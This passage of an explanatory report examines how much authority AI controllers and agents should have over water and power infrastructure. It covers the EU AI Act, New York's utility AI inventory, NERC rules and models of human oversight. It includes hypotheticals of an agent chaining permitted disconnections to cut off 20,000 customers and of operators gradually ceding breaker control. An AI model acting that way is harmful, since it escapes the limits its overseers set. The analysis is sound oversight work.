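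The first route has become narrower. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, explains in its introduction that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that systems meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation have no safety function. A supplier can therefore influence how the law treats its product through its description of it. The second route limits this influence, because a chlorine controller described as an optimiser can still cause a dangerous overdose.

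Recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. An overflow alarm on a tank fits that description, but the controller that runs the tank every day does not, even though it can do more damage.

| Learned system at a waterworks | Likely treatment under the Act |
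|---|---|
| Detects an imminent overflow and closes the inlet | High-risk, because its purpose is protection |
| Forecasts tomorrow's demand | Probably not high-risk |
| Chooses pump speeds to save electricity | Unclear, depending on what a failure could do |
| Sets the chlorine dose | High-risk by consequence, though recital 55 leaves room for argument |

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, keeping a person in the loop doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. An assistant that only advises could therefore be high-risk. The EU AI Act makes an exception for listed uses that present no significant risk of harm, as Jones Day explains in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Much of this interpretation comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk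 AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Duties of oversight, and when they start

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, here the utility. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the utility must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

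Under the EU AI Act, a learned controller can run in a closed loop, without a person approving each action, if someone can supervise and stop it. The Act does not require the utility to show that its operators would catch a reasonable share of the system's errors. Experiments on automation bias suggest they often would not. Article 15 lists backup plans as one possible way to make a system robust, so a utility could comply without keeping its old controller as a backup.

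These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them after entering into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for the listed uses, including infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, reports in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

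Older systems may be exempt for much longer. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, says that a high-risk system in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Suppose a private water company and a city's own waterworks both install the same dosing controller in November 2027. The city has to bring it into compliance within three years, while the company may never have to. The exemption matters because OT equipment stays in service for a long time. A company that retrains an exempt model every month will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

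The amendments also relaxed a duty related to operators' skills. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The stricter requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains.

### New York's inventory

New York's regulators have started with the simpler task of finding out what AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI. The order covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). Utilities must explain how they use AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International,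 2026). They must then report twice a year.

The first filings were due within 60 days, by about 16 November. National Grid, one of the larger utilities, said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and compliance. Until it receives the inventories, the regulator does not know how far the companies it supervises rely on AI.

Most of the AI uses that prompted the order do not involve controlling infrastructure. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The regulators' concerns include privacy and invented answers. Dennis DiBari of New York's Department of Public Service described AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that did not exist a few years ago.

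Knowing the type of model is useful but doesn't reveal how much authority it has. A generative model that drafts letters to customers is less dangerous than an old-fashioned regression model that sets a valve. Future reports would be more informative if utilities also had to state whether a system's output reaches equipment without approval, what takes over if the system fails, and when staff last tested that backup. Twice-yearly reports could then reveal that a system which only gave advice in March was acting without approval by September. Such records might also help the companies, since Wilden reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI at utilities.

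### Certified operators and licensed reactors

North American grid rules give authority to particular people. NERC's standard PER-003 requires companies to have certified operators run the high-voltage grid in real time. Another standard, COM-002, defines an "operating instruction" as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. Both were written before language models entered control rooms. An AI agent cannot hold a certificate, so it cannot take a certified operator's place.

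But these rules don't stop automatic equipment, such as relays, from acting while a certified operator is on duty. Grid companies also use remedial action schemes. These are fixed algorithms that detect a particular dangerous condition, such as the loss of two specific lines, and respond by disconnecting a generator or opening a breaker. Under the standard PRC-012, the regional reliability coordinator reviews each scheme before it goes into service, and planners re-evaluate it at least every five years.

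Reviewers of a remedial action scheme can read the list of conditions that trigger it and the action that follows each one, but nobody can write such a list for a language model. This weakens the argument a company could make that a learned controller or an agent is just another piece of automatic equipment. Choi's question about how certification rules for human operators would apply to AI is still open.

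Rules for nuclear power are stricter. Under long-standing US rules, only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls, and other equipment that could affect its power level may be operated only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. For decades, however, automatic protection systems have been able to shut down reactors without operator action.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes how regulators came to accept software in safety controls. The briefing grew out of research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, with a group of control-system suppliers that the International Society of Automation (ISA) brought together. It is not an official ISA position. In the 1990s, some safety controls ran on circuit boards whose logic engineers could test rigorously. By the early 2010s, small computers running well over 20,000 lines of code were replacing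 them. Some engineers consider 20,000 lines the upper limit for formal methods, which prove mathematically that software does only what it should. Plant owners offered performance tests instead, and discussed this substitution in many applications before the regulator approved the upgrades. For some systems whose failure could be extremely harmful, engineers enclosed the complex device in a simpler one that they could test fully.

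The owner of a nuclear plant has to justify new automation before using it. A water company can usually install a learned controller without asking a regulator to approve the model first. Aviation is closer to the nuclear approach. The EU's 2026 amendments leave detailed rules for AI safety components in aircraft to aviation law, and the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026).

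### Should a person approve every action?

PJM, CAISO and the developers of eGridGPT all leave the decision to a person, for good reasons. Someone is legally accountable for each action, operators keep practising their judgement, and a person may know something missing from the model's data, such as that a crew is still working on a line.

Checking every proposed change takes time and attention. If a system proposes 400 changes a day, checking them at two minutes each takes more than 13 hours. Operators will then start approving proposals without reading them, much as they dismiss alarms that are nearly always false. In practice, supporters of this position make an exception for relays and other fast protective devices, whose settings people approve in advance.

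### Autonomy within fixed bounds

An alternative is to let an AI system act alone where a mistake would do little harm and the company could quickly undo it. A small change in pump speed moves the level in the town's tank by a few centimetres, and the operator can reverse it. The chlorine dose is different because the company can't retrieve water that has left the plant.

The company has to ask whether it can reverse a command's effect, not just the command. An operator can reopen a valve a second after it closes, but if the valve closed too fast, the pressure surge may already have burst a pipe.

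Small actions can also add up. An agent allowed to disconnect up to 500 customers at a time without approval could do so 40 times in a minute and cut off 20,000 customers without breaking the rule. The limits therefore have to cover the total over an hour or a day as well as each action, and software that the agent can't change has to enforce them. These limits are hard to write, as the building managers in the commercial cooling experiments found.

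Bounded autonomy uses operators' attention better than requiring approval for every action, because operators see fewer proposals and the ones they see matter more. But it depends on engineers predicting the worst result of an action, which they are least able to do in unfamiliar conditions.

### Bright lines by function

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* bases an AI system's authority on the kind of AI and the importance of the system it controls. The suppliers sort controlled systems into three levels, using regulators' existing categories. The highest level covers reactor safety systems and grid control systems whose misuse could cause cascading blackouts. At that level, generative AI may guide an operator but must not act, and a person the briefing calls the "command broker" makes the decision. A person also decides at the middle level. Generative AI may take limited actions by itself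 only at the lowest level.

Other machine-learning systems are allowed to act alone at all three levels, even in safety systems. This is much more permissive than the joint guidance, in which CISA and its partners warn that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own.

The suppliers' reason is that machine learning can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and they consider it testable, whereas a language model's answers vary. A clear rule like this is easy to write into a contract and hard to argue away during a busy shift. But determinism is a poor test of safety, because a neural network with fixed parameters can make the same dangerous mistake every time, and nobody can test all its possible inputs. The briefing's main example of machine learning that acts alone is the nuclear protection software, which the briefing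 describes as running safety algorithms that circuit boards used to run. Those algorithms appear to be fixed, so the software's good record is weak evidence about learned models.

One of the briefing's own scenarios also weakens its case. An operator called Jim sets the maximum load for a station that charges electric cars. His AI assistant recommends a limit based on a learned forecast. The forecast is wrong, but Jim, acting as command broker, doesn't notice and accepts the limit. The supply line overloads, and the area loses power. The fictional investigators recommend connecting Jim's system to live grid data and adding software checks, which would have helped however much authority the company had given the AI.

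### Does a duty of oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. In his view, this makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and lets the agencies and vendors behind it avoid responsibility when it does harm.

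Elish (2019) describes how blame falls on the operator instead of the technology. *Moral Crumple Zones* compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. One of its cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

For example, a utility might buy a controller that it can't fully verify after its lawyers point out that an operator can override it. If the controller makes a plausible error at 3 am a year later and the operator misses it, the inquiry would find that the operator failed to intervene.

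One reply to Green is that a water company can measure how well its operators supervise, because it is clear whether a tank has overflowed. Green studied decisions about people, such as those in courts and welfare offices, where even experts may disagree about the right answer. The reply is fair for common errors but much less convincing for rare ones, which are the main reason for having a supervisor.

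Defenders of oversight laws can also point out that the EU Act puts duties on the provider as well as the utility, and requires overseers to have training and authority. That should make it harder to blame an operator who had neither. Gaube and colleagues argue for several layers of oversight, so that the person on shift is not the only safeguard. These measures improve on a bare rule that a human must be in the loop, but they don't fully answer Green's criticism, because a company can satisfy them without evidence that its oversight works.

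Green would make an agency justify its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than simply remove the person. The agency would submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. A utility could produce some of that evidence during a trial. Suppose engineers hide 20 bad recommendations among 1,000 and the operators catch 12. The company could then assume in its safety case that operators catch about 60 per cent of such errors, although with only 20 examples the true figure could be from about 36 to 81 per cent. If the plant is safe only when operators catch 95 per cent, the company needs a better safety layer or a different controller.

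### An agent and a circuit breaker

Suppose a transmission line is carrying 110 per cent of its normal rating, a load it can withstand for 20 minutes. An AI agent built on a language model finds that opening one breaker would reroute enough power to cut the line's load to 92 per cent, and a power-flow solver confirms this. Is the agent allowed to open the breaker?

| Position or rule | Language-model agent | Learned switching model | Remedial action scheme |
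|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Proposes | Proposes | Acts, after review in advance |
| Autonomy within fixed bounds | Proposes, because an error could spread | Proposes, for the same reason | Acts |
| The suppliers' bright line | Proposes | May act | Acts |
| Joint agency guidance | Proposes | Usually proposes | Acts |
| EU AI Act, if the system is high-risk | May act if a person can oversee and stop it | The same | Mostly outside the Act |

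Opening a breaker can be hard to reverse, which makes it less suited to autonomy than its speed suggests. The breaker opens in a fraction of a second and can close again almost as fast, but once a line is open, power takes other routes and the voltages at the line's two ends can move out of step. If the difference becomes too large, protective equipment blocks the breaker from closing. This happened in Arizona and southern California on 8 September 2011, when operators expected to restore a major line within minutes but the difference across it was too great, according to the joint report by NERC and the federal energy regulator. The blackout that followed took 11 minutes to develop and cut off about 2.7 million customers.

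In the example, the operator has 20 minutes. Checking the proposal might take five, so requiring approval does little harm and the agent's speed brings almost no benefit. Besides the agent's own summary, the operator should see a separate study on current data, the effect of losing one more line, and a list of crews at work nearby. If the line could withstand the overload for only 30 seconds, nobody would have time to approve anything, but a language model would still be a bad choice because engineers could study that overload in advance and build a remedial action scheme for it.

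If a breaker feeds a spare transformer that carries no load, the agent could reasonably open it and report afterwards, because a mistake would disconnect nobody. Fixed bounds allow for the difference between this breaker and one that supplies customers. The suppliers' bright line does not, at least when one highly critical control system operates both, because it depends on the importance of the system rather than the action.

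The suppliers' briefing also includes a fictional story about how authority might shift. Operators find an AI tool helpful, come to depend on it, and eventually let it control breakers because it has proved faster than they are and makes fewer errors. Each step is reasonable, and a good operating record makes the last one tempting, but such records are weak evidence about rare failures. A utility could make that last step a formal decision by treating any AI tool that moves from proposing actions to taking them as new automatic equipment, which needs the same outside review as a remedial action scheme before it is used on the grid.
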